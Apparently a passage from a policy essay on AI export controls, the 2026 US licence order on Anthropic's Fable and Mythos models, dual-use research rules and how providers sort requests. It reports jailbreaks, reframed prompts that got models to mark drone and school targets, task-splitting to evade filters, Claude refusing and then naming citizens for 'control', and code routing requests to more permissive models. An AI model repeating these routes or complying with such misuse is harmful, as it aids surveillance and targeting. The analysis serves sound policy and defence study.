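Section 744.22, on military intelligence, combines the last three. The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the control in *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021), and the current text is in its *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*. An exporter needs a licence for any item under the regulations if it has "knowledge" that the item is meant, even partly, for a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or certain other countries. It also needs one if the item is for a "military-intelligence end user" of those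 countries, wherever that user is. The Bureau reviews applications with a presumption of denial.

The end-use definition is limited to military items intended to support "the actions or functions" of a military-intelligence end user. It covers developing, producing, operating, installing, maintaining or repairing those items, or building something into them. A military-intelligence end user is any intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU.

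Suppose a company sells the GRU a program that transcribes phone calls. The sale needs a licence because of the buyer, even though it may fall outside the end-use definition because the program is not a military item. Suppose instead that the company sells a private workshop in Russia a replacement camera for a military reconnaissance drone. The workshop isn't an intelligence organisation, but the end-use definition covers the sale if the drone supports such an organisation.

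In neither case does it matter whether a strike or an arrest follows. Intelligence organisations mostly collect and interpret information, and the section treats helping them do so as reason enough for control. Under a rule built this way, the Israeli army's Unit 8200 would have needed permission even to have phone calls translated, as it now would under OpenAI's policy. (Section 744.22 itself doesn't apply to Israel.)

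These definitions can also be unclear, and "support" can be as hard to define as "analysis". In July 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed to clarify what counts as "support" when Americans assist foreign intelligence services.

### An analytic tool on the control list

In January 2020 the US government put a purely analytic tool on its control list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence to export certain image software to any country except Canada. The rule covered software "specially designed" for training a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of model that is good at recognising objects in pictures, to analyse geospatial imagery and point clouds. The software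 also had to do all of the following:

1. Give the user a graphical interface for picking out objects, such as vehicles or houses, as positive and negative examples.
2. Adjust the positive examples for scale, colour and rotation, so that they vary less.
3. Train the network on the examples to detect the object.
4. Use the trained network to find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern.

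The software performs only the "find" step of the targeting cycle, and this description does not mention a weapon. The Bureau, with the agreement of the Defense and State departments, controlled it on the standard ground for its category, which is that such items may give the United States "a significant military or intelligence advantage" or that foreign policy justifies the control.

The wording was very narrow. A developer could apparently have avoided it by replacing the graphical interface with typed commands, or by selling a finished truck detector without the tools to train one. A general-purpose model that recognises trucks would probably also fall outside it, because it was not specially designed to train such a network. Exporters can tell exactly what a list like this covers, but they can design around it, and it quickly goes out of date.

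The listing was also temporary, lasting a year at a time while the United States sought agreement from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The pandemic prevented the group from formally meeting in 2020 and cut short its discussions in 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) therefore extended the control a second time, to 6 January 2023. Keeping the control after that date required either a permanent listing or a published finding by the under secretary in charge. Otherwise the software became EAR99, so an exporter should check for a later notice before assuming the control still applies. Even as EAR99, the software would need a licence if the buyer were the GRU.

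### The licence requirement for Fable and Mythos

The US government first used export controls to restrict access to an AI model on 12 June 2026, when Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, anywhere in the world. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, because the regulations treat releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

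*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, and the other is section 744.22(b), under which the Bureau can inform a company that it needs a licence because there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use. This notice takes the place of the exporter's own knowledge, so an exporter that had no idea who its customers were would still have to comply.

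Freifeld reported for Reuters that the letter warned that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. But the order applied to every foreign national, so civilians with no link to military intelligence also needed a licence. Members of Congress asked the department for the factual basis of its finding, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026).

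The two sides disagreed about what the danger was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out both accounts. The government was concerned about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards, which a company had reportedly demonstrated on Fable. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them.

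Both descriptions could be true of the same request. Reading code for flaws is analysis, and defenders do it every day, but an attacker needs the same list of flaws. Sorting the task into a tier would not have resolved the dispute, which depended on how serious the flaws were and who was asking.

Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the letter did not cover.

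### Does using a model count as exporting it?

Many lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, but someone who uses Claude through a website only exchanges text with the model, whose weights stay on the company's servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Bureau took the same view of remote access to software. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the Bureau already had that power.

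The regulations don't treat giving a foreigner a compiled program as a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. This counts against the government's possible reply that access to a model lets some of the technology out through distillation, in which a rival sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers.

Rozenshtein offers the government a better argument. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as ones that help someone carry out a cyberattack. This would support controlling those answers, but not obviously cutting off a foreign user who wants help with a cover letter, unless the company's filters were too weak to separate controlled answers from harmless ones.

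No court settled the question. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to have the order set aside. Three days later, a second letter from Lutnick let named organisations and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mayer Brown reports that the letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff but kept the licence requirement for Fable 5. On 30 June a third letter withdrew the requirement for both models, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and access returned the next day. Legion then dropped its suit, as its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

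### What happened to the end-use rule

An end-use rule works only if the seller can tell buyers apart. A seller can do that when shipping a machine to a named factory. Anthropic said its model was deployed to hundreds of millions of people, whose purposes it often couldn't know and whose nationality it couldn't check quickly. A rule about military intelligence therefore became a rule about foreigners, and then the model was shut down for everyone.

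R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. Inspectors can track a machine by its serial number and visit the warehouse where it is kept, but they can't do this for a cloud service. Users can hide their location with commercial software, and nothing in the order stopped an American from asking a question and forwarding the answer abroad.

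This is slightly overstated. The regulations have long covered intangible technology, and a cloud provider has some advantages over a shipper. Anthropic kept Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. It can also cut off an account at any time, whereas a manufacturer can't switch off most machines after delivery. But Anthropic lacked a reliable way to connect an account to a person and a purpose.

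The second letter avoided this problem by naming organisations the government trusted, instead of asking Anthropic to pick out the dangerous users. Many of these organisations operate or defend critical infrastructure. Checking a customer against a short list is fairly easy, even when the product is a general-purpose model. But everyone else had to wait, including many harmless users whom nobody had thought to list.

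Other companies also can't tell from the episode which capabilities would prompt a similar letter. According to S&P Global (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said at a July hearing that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and didn't need one, and that the government had evaluated the models' risks itself. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) objects that the private letters produced no published standard for what had triggered the order or what had satisfied the government.

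### China's draft controls the copy and leaves access alone

Four months later, on 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft rule that avoids the dispute about access. It would add 23 AI technologies to the country's catalogue of banned and restricted technology exports. The public could comment until 15 November.

In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, Xie and Huang (2026) report for the news agency Xinhua that China's commerce ministry considers it an export when restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model locally overseas counts as an export, but letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface doesn't. A company that runs the model in its own cloud abroad can get an automatic licence.

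A Chinese developer can apply this rule easily, because it knows whether it has handed over a copy. Handing over a copy is also the more serious step, since the developer can't take it back. But the export rule would not apply if a foreign intelligence service queried a restricted Chinese model through a website. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) suggests that the distinction between copies and online access could let developers such as DeepSeek keep expanding abroad while Beijing gains more oversight of technology transfers. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that an account linked to state television has said AI companies can carry on their commercial efforts as usual.

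The draft draws something close to a line between analysis and action. It requires a licence to export AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities, and it bans the export of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Finding a flaw is analysis, while writing code to attack it is much closer to action. The draft uses this difference to set how strict each control is, and exempts neither activity. That seems a better use of the distinction than treating analysis as harmless.

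The draft would also restrict exports by purpose. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exporting the core technology of AI agents that serve national defence or core government affairs. Until the final catalogue takes effect, the notice from China's Ministry of Commerce, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), requires exporters to register the recipient, destination and intended use of any listed technology.

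### What a provider could copy

A rule about users and purposes still applies when an output is passed on, because the user, such as an intelligence unit, stays the same. This makes the method attractive for military and police customers, since a provider can learn a good deal from their names alone.

Restricting by end use and end user helps much less with the company that has 200 job applications. The end user is an ordinary employer and the end use is hiring, which is legitimate. Both are the same whether the model summarises the applications or rejects 150 applicants, so the provider would still need a rule about scores or decisions.

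The method also depends on powers that a provider doesn't have. The Bureau can make exporters apply for a licence and disclose everything they know about the end use, and exporters who ignore the rules risk prosecution. Enforcement is still expensive, and S&P Global reports that the Bureau wants to raise its budget for it from $122 million to $301 million. A provider can ask customers about their plans and close the accounts of those it catches lying, but it can't fine them or search their offices. How well it can check their answers is a separate problem.

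Restrictions on end users will always catch some harmless uses. If the GRU bought a payroll program for its canteen staff, the seller would need a licence, and few people would object to that requirement. The problem becomes serious when the restricted group is as broad as "foreign nationals". A provider could limit the problem by restricting only narrow groups, such as military intelligence units and police forces, requiring them to get approval even for translation, and publishing its grounds for approving or refusing. Ordinary customers could then translate whatever they liked, but a front company could still sign up under an innocent name.

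A rule based on end use and end user helps little when the user is respectable and the purpose is good but the result could be dangerous. For example, a university laboratory studying how a virus spreads would pass almost any check on its identity and intentions.

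## Restricting by foreseeable result: rules for dual-use research

A laboratory that studies how a virus spreads may find out how to make it spread faster. Its scientists may want to recognise a dangerous strain early, but someone else could use the same finding to create one. Such research is called dual-use because it can serve beneficial and harmful purposes with little or no change, so asking the scientists about their purpose doesn't help much. The US government, which funds much of this work, instead considers what it can reasonably expect a project to produce. If it expects a more dangerous virus, the project needs special review or gets no money, even if everyone involved hopes to make a vaccine.

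### From the Fink report to the 2026 policy

The approach goes back to *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004), known as the Fink report, by a committee of the US National Research Council. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that other experts should discuss before anyone carried them out or published the details. They included experiments that would make a vaccine ineffective, make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs, or help it spread. The categories describe results, so a reviewer can apply them without knowing the scientist's aim.

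In 2012 the government adopted a similar list for research it funded, but applied it to only 15 pathogens and toxins. In 2014 it also required scientists to tell their institutions about worrying projects. Medical Xpress (2014) reported that officials had recently checked a few hundred projects on the 15 agents and found a handful that needed special attention.

Rules based on a list of pathogens don't cover research on pathogens outside the list. In 2022 a federal advisory board proposed reviewing research on less lethal pathogens too, since Covid kills a small share of the people it infects but still devastated the world, as Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported for The New York Times. In May 2024 the White House put dual-use research and potential pandemic pathogens under one policy. *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (Science, 2024) reports that more studies would need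 review, though fewer than under an earlier proposal.

A year later, President Trump signed an executive order suspending federally funded research that might count as "dangerous gain-of-function", meaning that it makes a pathogen more dangerous. The order also called for a new policy, which arrived in July 2026. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens and bans federal funding for any research that meets two conditions:

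- It "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat, and bringing back an extinct one.
- It could have serious consequences for society, such as so many hospital admissions that the health system stops working properly.

Only the first verb in the first condition is about what the scientists want, so the ban covers a team trying to weaken a virus if its experiments carry a substantial risk of strengthening it and the consequences could be serious.

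A second category covers research with the potential for such an outcome, which means that scientists in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". Results that are possible but highly unlikely don't count. The government may fund research in this category if an independent board finds that it doesn't meet the definition of the banned kind.

### Who assesses the research, and when

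The scientist makes the first assessment, and several other people then check it:

1. Before applying for money, the lead scientist states in writing whether the project falls into either category.
2. If it might, a committee at the scientist's institution, with at least five expert members, helps to weigh the risks and benefits.
3. The funding agency checks the scientist's answer, including an answer of "no".
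4. The independent board reviews the potentially dangerous projects that an agency wants to fund, normally within 90 days. It may also audit up to a quarter of the "no" answers each year.

The assessment continues after the work begins. Suppose a team is testing a drug and notices that the surviving virus spreads more easily than before. If the research may now meet the definition of banned research, the team must stop immediately and tell its institution and the agency within 24 hours. In 2014, a White House official quoted by Medical Xpress said institutions were involved because scientists know their own research best and new concerns can arise after the government's review.

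This is an advantage over a one-time label. At Minab, an analyst's note that the building had changed use never reached commanders. Under the dual-use research rules, a scientist who notices a comparable change must report it to a named recipient by a deadline.

The system still depends on honest disclosure, because the scientist who first judges the project also wants the grant. Answering "yes" leads to a committee review and a wait of perhaps three months. A scientist who wrongly answers "no" may lose current funding and be ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years, which could close a laboratory. The penalty should discourage lying, but it also gives honest scientists a reason to avoid the subject.

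### Do broad rules stop useful research?

Many scientists expect that. ASM (2026), an association of microbiologists, objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the difference between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told Reardon (2026) that the policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the government intended to discourage all infectious disease research. She was "cautiously optimistic" about the 2024 policy (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024), so she doesn't oppose every such rule.

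The suspension shows how broadly such rules can apply. Agencies paused 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it is unlikely to cause the next pandemic. The tuberculosis projects may have been included because studying drug resistance can mean working with resistant bacteria, and resistance is one of the seven outcomes. NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, a status page from the main US funder of medical research, still listed the flagged projects as paused in September 2026. They can enter the new review only when the board exists and the agencies have issued their guidance, which was due in mid-November.

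The government disagrees that the rules are vague. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the federal office for health preparedness, describes the policy as a single, clear standard that replaces several subjective ones. It adds that the policy isn't meant to impede basic research and doesn't prohibit work on essential medical products.

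The scientists have the stronger argument. Whether a project is banned or only needs review depends on whether the risk of a bad outcome is "substantial", which nobody can measure before the experiment. Two honest virologists might estimate the risk at 5% and 20%, and the policy sets no numerical threshold for judging either estimate. Worked examples would help. In a white paper described in the biodefense newsletter Pandora Report (2026), David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz ask the people who run such reviews to suggest some.

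Another complaint, besides vagueness, is that the rules might prohibit useful work. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM says the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Those investments would reduce accidents, but they wouldn't stop someone from misusing a published result.

### Why computational work is mostly exempt

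The 2026 policy doesn't prohibit research done purely on a computer, even if the scientist uses a model to design a new form of pathogen, unless an institution, person or country on the government's list of concern is involved. The policy applies as soon as a proposal includes plans to make the design in a laboratory. For work that stays on the computer, the White House will only convene a group to monitor developments in AI and biology.

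This comes close to a line between analysis and action. A design can't infect anyone, and reviewers can still stop the work at the laboratory step, but only if the policy covers whoever takes that step. The government can merely encourage laboratories without federal funding to follow similar procedures, and it has no influence over a foreign laboratory that obtains the design. The policy also counts an "information hazard" as a possible harm to society, which fits awkwardly with exempting work that produces only information.

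DNA suppliers could provide another checkpoint. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who signed a June 2026 letter asking lawmakers to require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

In 2022, the US advisory board was already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, held a workshop in 2025 because the existing rules focused on physical laboratory work and gave little help in judging computational studies. UKRI's *Statement on research with potential misuse risk*, from Britain's main public research funder, explicitly includes research tools and technologies, so it can cover a model as well as an experiment.

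*AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that officials should evaluate only the riskiest classes of biological model, because trying to control a vast amount of AI research would probably do more harm than good. It recommends letting regulators revise those classes as the technology changes, for instance to include models that can run laboratory experiments by themselves.

### A toxicity score used in reverse

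The exemption matters for the predictive tier because the same prediction can serve opposite purposes. Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed this in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022). Their company used one model to propose drug molecules and another to predict how toxic each would be, so that the search could avoid poisons. When a conference asked them to consider how someone could misuse their technology, they changed the search so that it rewarded toxicity, and the system proposed toxic molecules. They did this as a warning and made none of the molecules.

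People can use the same score to search for the lowest or the highest values, and a more accurate score improves both searches. This is also true outside chemistry. A lender can use its estimates of who will struggle to repay to avoid bad loans or to find people to trap in them. A commander can use a military program that estimates civilian deaths to choose the strike that kills the fewest civilians or, to terrorise a city, the one that kills the most.

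The 2026 policy wouldn't have covered Urbina's exercise, since the policy concerns biological agents and the exercise was purely computational. Even a broader rule might have missed it, because a test based on foreseeable results works only if somebody thinks of the result. The researchers had spent years building such models, but they wrote that the possibility of misuse had never occurred to them before the invitation.

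Toxicity prediction protects patients, so a sensible rule would allow it and restrict searching for highly toxic compounds. Anthropic's Usage Policy has a similar rule, which prohibits using Claude to design or modify biological or chemical agents to "adjust or optimize" properties such as lethality and transmissibility. Because the rule includes design, it goes further than the government's policy and covers work done entirely on a computer. The word "adjust" is too broad, since weakening a virus for a vaccine also adjusts how harmful it is. However, the rule appears under a heading about weapons and presumably isn't aimed at vaccines.

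### Five biology cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) shows how hard such rules are to apply. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. The company says the scientists evaded its regional restrictions, but doesn't claim that any of them intended harm. An automatic filter that checks exchanges with Claude for high-risk biology treated the five cases differently.

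| Research | What the filter did | What Claude helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Blocked a grant application for making the virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Later edited research documents from the same effort |
| Avian influenza | Kept the work off the company's stronger models | Weaker models helped with planning, data analysis and editing |
| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | Allowed the work, because it focused on weakening a virus | Drafted an entire grant application in about an hour |
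| Animal venoms | Largely allowed the work | Helped build a collection of toxins and a program to optimise them, with new medicines as the stated goal |
| Other toxins | Largely allowed the work | Helped redesign toxins and write progress reports |

Almost everything in the right-hand column would pass as analysis, or as ordinary writing and programming. In the chikungunya case, the filter blocked the project when the application described what the virus would gain. Claude edited the later documents, which emphasised what the virus had lost. Claude also wrote much of the code that let the scientists' access platform send sensitive biology questions to other companies' more permissive models. The developer had presented this routing as a way to handle excessive refusals.

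The reasoning about the toxicity score also applies to the orthopoxvirus case. Knowing how a virus disables the immune system helps one scientist weaken the virus and could help another preserve or strengthen that ability. The last case lacked honest disclosure. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in reports to a national research programme, so anyone reviewing the project from those reports would have learned little about its likely results.

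Some experts are less worried than Anthropic. According to Pandora Report, the virologist Kristian Andersen thought much of the work resembled ordinary virology and involved mutations already found in nature. Gregory Koblentz, a biosecurity expert, wasn't surprised that scientists hid their location to use a tool they now find indispensable, or that some had military ties, since the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because Anthropic withheld the institutions and many of the scientific details. Anthropic's own wider search supports a fairly calm reading, since it found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to adversarial state institutions, and most were ordinary civilian science.

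### Verifying the scientist

The venom and toxin cases got through because Anthropic had designed its filter mainly to keep novices from making known weapons. The company concludes that a filter can't reliably identify intent in expert work, and so can't allow all the beneficial uses while blocking the harmful ones. It now thinks it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, with filters still applied to the most dangerous material. Its Usage Policy mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program, through which scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards.

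This adds a check on the end user to a judgement about results. It should reduce the chilling effect on a vaccine researcher at a well-known university, who would otherwise face the strict biology limits on models such as Claude Fable 5. A good scientist at a small or unfamiliar institution may have more trouble passing that check.

Verification could also give a provider some of the institutional help it lacks. By mid-January 2027, every American institution that receives federal life sciences funding must have a review committee. A provider could ask an applicant what the committee concluded and require the applicant to report any change in the expected results. The committee may have no conclusions about purely computational projects, however, because the policy does not cover most of them.

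Most other customers have no such committee, but sometimes the provider can predict the result without one. If an employer has a model score 200 job applicants, it will probably reject the low scorers, so the provider has good reason to put conditions on the scoring. Asking what result is foreseeable helps much less with an army's translations. Some of the thousands of intercepted calls will foreseeably lead to an arrest, but nobody can tell which before translating them.

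Verifying individuals can also fail when researchers don't know what their work is for. Anthropic's example is Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive science. A check on any one of them would have found a qualified scientist with an honest account of the research, so a provider also has to find out who runs the institution and what it does with the results.

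## Sorting requests as they arrive

An AI provider usually knows much less about its users than a funding agency knows about its scientists. When a request arrives, the provider has the prompt, any attached files and the rest of the conversation. It also has the account's email address, apparent location and any earlier requests it has kept. If a business has built a product on the model, the provider may know almost nothing about the people using that product. Anthropic suggests that such businesses assign IDs to their users, but lets them choose whether to share the IDs with it.

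Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks whether anyone is visible in it. Judged by the prompt alone, this is purely a request for description. An earlier message might mention that the photograph came from an armed drone, and the account history might show that the user has asked the same question about 3,000 other photographs since the morning. But a reviewer could only tell whether a "yes" triggers a bombing by examining the system around the model.

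Providers have three main tools for sorting requests. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests. A separate model, called a classifier, can check the exchange for one kind of violation as it happens. Staff can investigate an account afterwards and look for patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes all three. If a classifier detects signs that a user wants spam or malware, for example, the company can add instructions that steer Claude's answer or, in a few cases, stop the answer entirely. These classifiers look for particular harms and don't sort requests into analysis and action. That distinction comes mostly from the model's training on what to refuse.

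### What models refuse

Shoker and Dorsey point out that the tests that decide whether a lab can sell a model don't cover international law or military decision support. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to fill part of that gap with 519 multiple-choice questions based on US documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The questions fall into 12 categories, arranged by a common description of military decision-making: observe, orient, decide, act. One question is about what limits an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the unit must take feasible precautions.

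Johns and colleagues tested 21 models, though their table of average scores lists only 20. The averages range from 81.1% for Mistral 7B to 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0. The best models scored above 93% in most categories and were especially reliable on mission-specific rules of engagement, weapons control status (when troops may fire) and identifying hostile forces. Even strong models did worse on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees.

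The researchers conclude that models are better at observing, or picking out the facts of a situation, than at orienting and deciding. That would support a policy that trusts models with analysis, but the category results don't fit the conclusion well. Moral reasoning, one of the weakest categories, belongs to "observe" in the researchers' scheme, while identifying hostile forces belongs to "orient" and weapons control to "decide".

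Refusals were rare. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, 9 of 519 (1.7%), and most models refused none. Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refused some questions about weapons control, apparently because of words such as "engage", and Qwen refused some about the law of neutrality. The breakdown by category is slightly unreliable, since the paper spreads DeepSeek R1's seven refusals over nine categories.

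All the questions on this test are legitimate and every refusal counts as a mistake, so a low refusal rate is not evidence that models help too readily. The test measures knowledge of the rules, and a model that explains proportionality perfectly could still rank targets for anyone who asks.

The same models can behave very differently when the questions change. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) used 221 questions that US Army veterans had written as realistic examples of what a model might treat as unsafe. GPT-5 Mini, which refused nothing in ARMOR 2025, answered 3.5% of them. DeepSeek R1, which had the second-highest number of refusals in ARMOR 2025, answered 66.7%, more than any other public model. GPT-5 Nano had the lowest rate, 1.5%. Refusal seems to depend heavily on the subject and wording of a question,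 and very little on the model's knowledge of the law.

FitzGerald and colleagues work for a company that develops military models, so they have an interest in showing that public models refuse too much. They also count every question as legitimate because soldiers would ask it, but a provider can't assume that a soldier is asking. The same question about how a terrorist group plans its attacks could come from a soldier defending a base or from a new member of the group.

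### Marking targets in aerial pictures

Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) tests something much closer to the line between analysis and action. The company, which evaluates AI models, didn't ask any model to order a strike, because models typically refuse to do that. It asked for the information that comes just before:

- In one exercise, models marked targets in images from drones over a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine, which contained civilians, journalists and ambulances as well as soldiers.
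- In another, they reported whether people were visible in a series of drone images. A strike followed each positive report, and the model then received a picture of the aftermath.
- In the last, they marked and ranked targets in real satellite images of Minab, where the school stands beside a military complex.

*AI models easily coaxed into identifying military targets, study finds* (Terrill, 2026) reports that about half of the commercial models identified targets as soon as the researchers asked, and almost all did when the researchers framed the request differently. "About half" is a simplification, since every model marked targets at least some of the time. According to *You Can Trick Claude Into Drone Striking Civilians and Wounded Soldiers* (Wilkins, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 marked at least one target 71% of the time, compared with 36% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 6%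 for GPT-6 Astra. The same Usage Policy covers all three Claude models, so whether a user got a target depended a good deal on which one they picked.

The models' results varied similarly on the images of Minab. EconoTimes' *AI Models Marked Civilians and Iran School as Military Targets in Tests* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 marked the school as a target in 69% of 32 trials, while three OpenAI models never marked it under the plain request. Those three models may have recognised that it was a school, but GPT-6 Astra marked so few targets anywhere that it may have declined the task.

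The exercise with the aftermath pictures is the hardest case for a policy based on task type. Saying whether a person is visible is description, and a reviewer who saw only one prompt would allow it. But the conversation showed what the descriptions were for, and most models continued after the pictures showed casualties. Extra context helps little if the model still classifies the task as harmless.

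No classifier blocked any of the requests. Anthropic said the tested examples broke its rules and that it was developing more safeguards. OpenAI said it was working on updates covering drones. Anthropic's policy prohibits work on targeting, but for now its models mostly decline only at the decision to strike, which is roughly where the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons begins to apply.

Vals AI did not measure the models' accuracy or whether their choices complied with the law of war, and most of its drone scenes were artificial. General-purpose models are also too slow and too large to steer a live attack from a drone. Vals AI thinks a more realistic danger is that someone will use these models to label large amounts of battlefield footage and then train a smaller targeting system on the labels.

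### Surveillance that passed as office work

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse shows how the same sorting worked on real users. Its surveillance cases involve a commercial vendor and people linked to the governments of China, Iran and Mali. The cases show which requests got through, but they can't be used to estimate how often the company's safeguards fail, because it chose them for being notable.

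Two units associated with Iranian security agencies used 16 accounts. Claude refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but many of their requests for surveillance software got past Anthropic's safeguards. Other officers then used that software to identify and profile people. The refusals stopped Claude from writing some profiles, but the units still got software that could help them produce many more.

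In Mali, a consultant who probably worked with the state intelligence service used Claude to write most of a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. The service can request a dossier on any phone number, and the software doesn't require a court order. Other models, running on the service's own computers, analysed all the dossiers, so a filter that checked requests to Claude for dossiers on private citizens would have found nothing. Writing such software also doesn't fit any of the three tiers well, since the programmer neither describes a particular person nor does anything to one.

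The Chinese cases look more like ordinary analysis. One operator had Claude translate and summarise material about religious leaders and fill in standard templates, which had a heading for leverage officials could exploit. A contractor used it to score news and social media posts by political sensitivity for government briefings, some of which recommended enforcement. In another case, Claude at first refused to produce a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing dissent. After further prompting, it named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean a coercive summons or close monitoring of someone's movements and messages.

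| What the user asked for | Tier | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit profiles of individuals (Iran) | Analytical | Claude refused |
| Software for surveillance (Iran, Mali) | None fits well | Claude wrote much of it |
| Translations, summaries and filled-in templates (China) | Analytical | Claude produced them |
| Political sensitivity scores (China) | Analytical or predictive | Claude produced them |
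| A list of people to control (China) | Operational | Claude refused, then complied |

A request's tier predicts the outcome poorly. Claude refused some analysis and produced some of the most dangerous output in the report, and it mostly refused requests that sounded bad. An official who writes in ordinary bureaucratic language has a decent chance of sounding harmless, even when their office carries out repression.

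Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios in *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that AI is making state surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target. That is only mildly reassuring, because the religious affairs operation once needed many teams of analysts, and a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month.

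### Why splitting a job defeats the label

Some users hide a prohibited job by asking for it in small pieces. Anthropic's report also covers six cases of work on conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests, but the group concealed what the software was for and divided the work so that no single session revealed the whole aim. A Russian buyer for military and other government customers asked for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that Anthropic calls "individually mundane". In another case, involving spying software aimed at Iranians, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests but refused less consistently once the user broke the work into smaller tasks.

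A filter can label each request correctly and still misjudge the project the requests add up to. Thousands of shops need a page where an employee types in a phone number and sees a customer's record. A surveillance agency needs nearly the same page, and a filter can't stop the agency at that step without stopping the shops. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give a simpler example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks, and a single click isn't enough to tell which.

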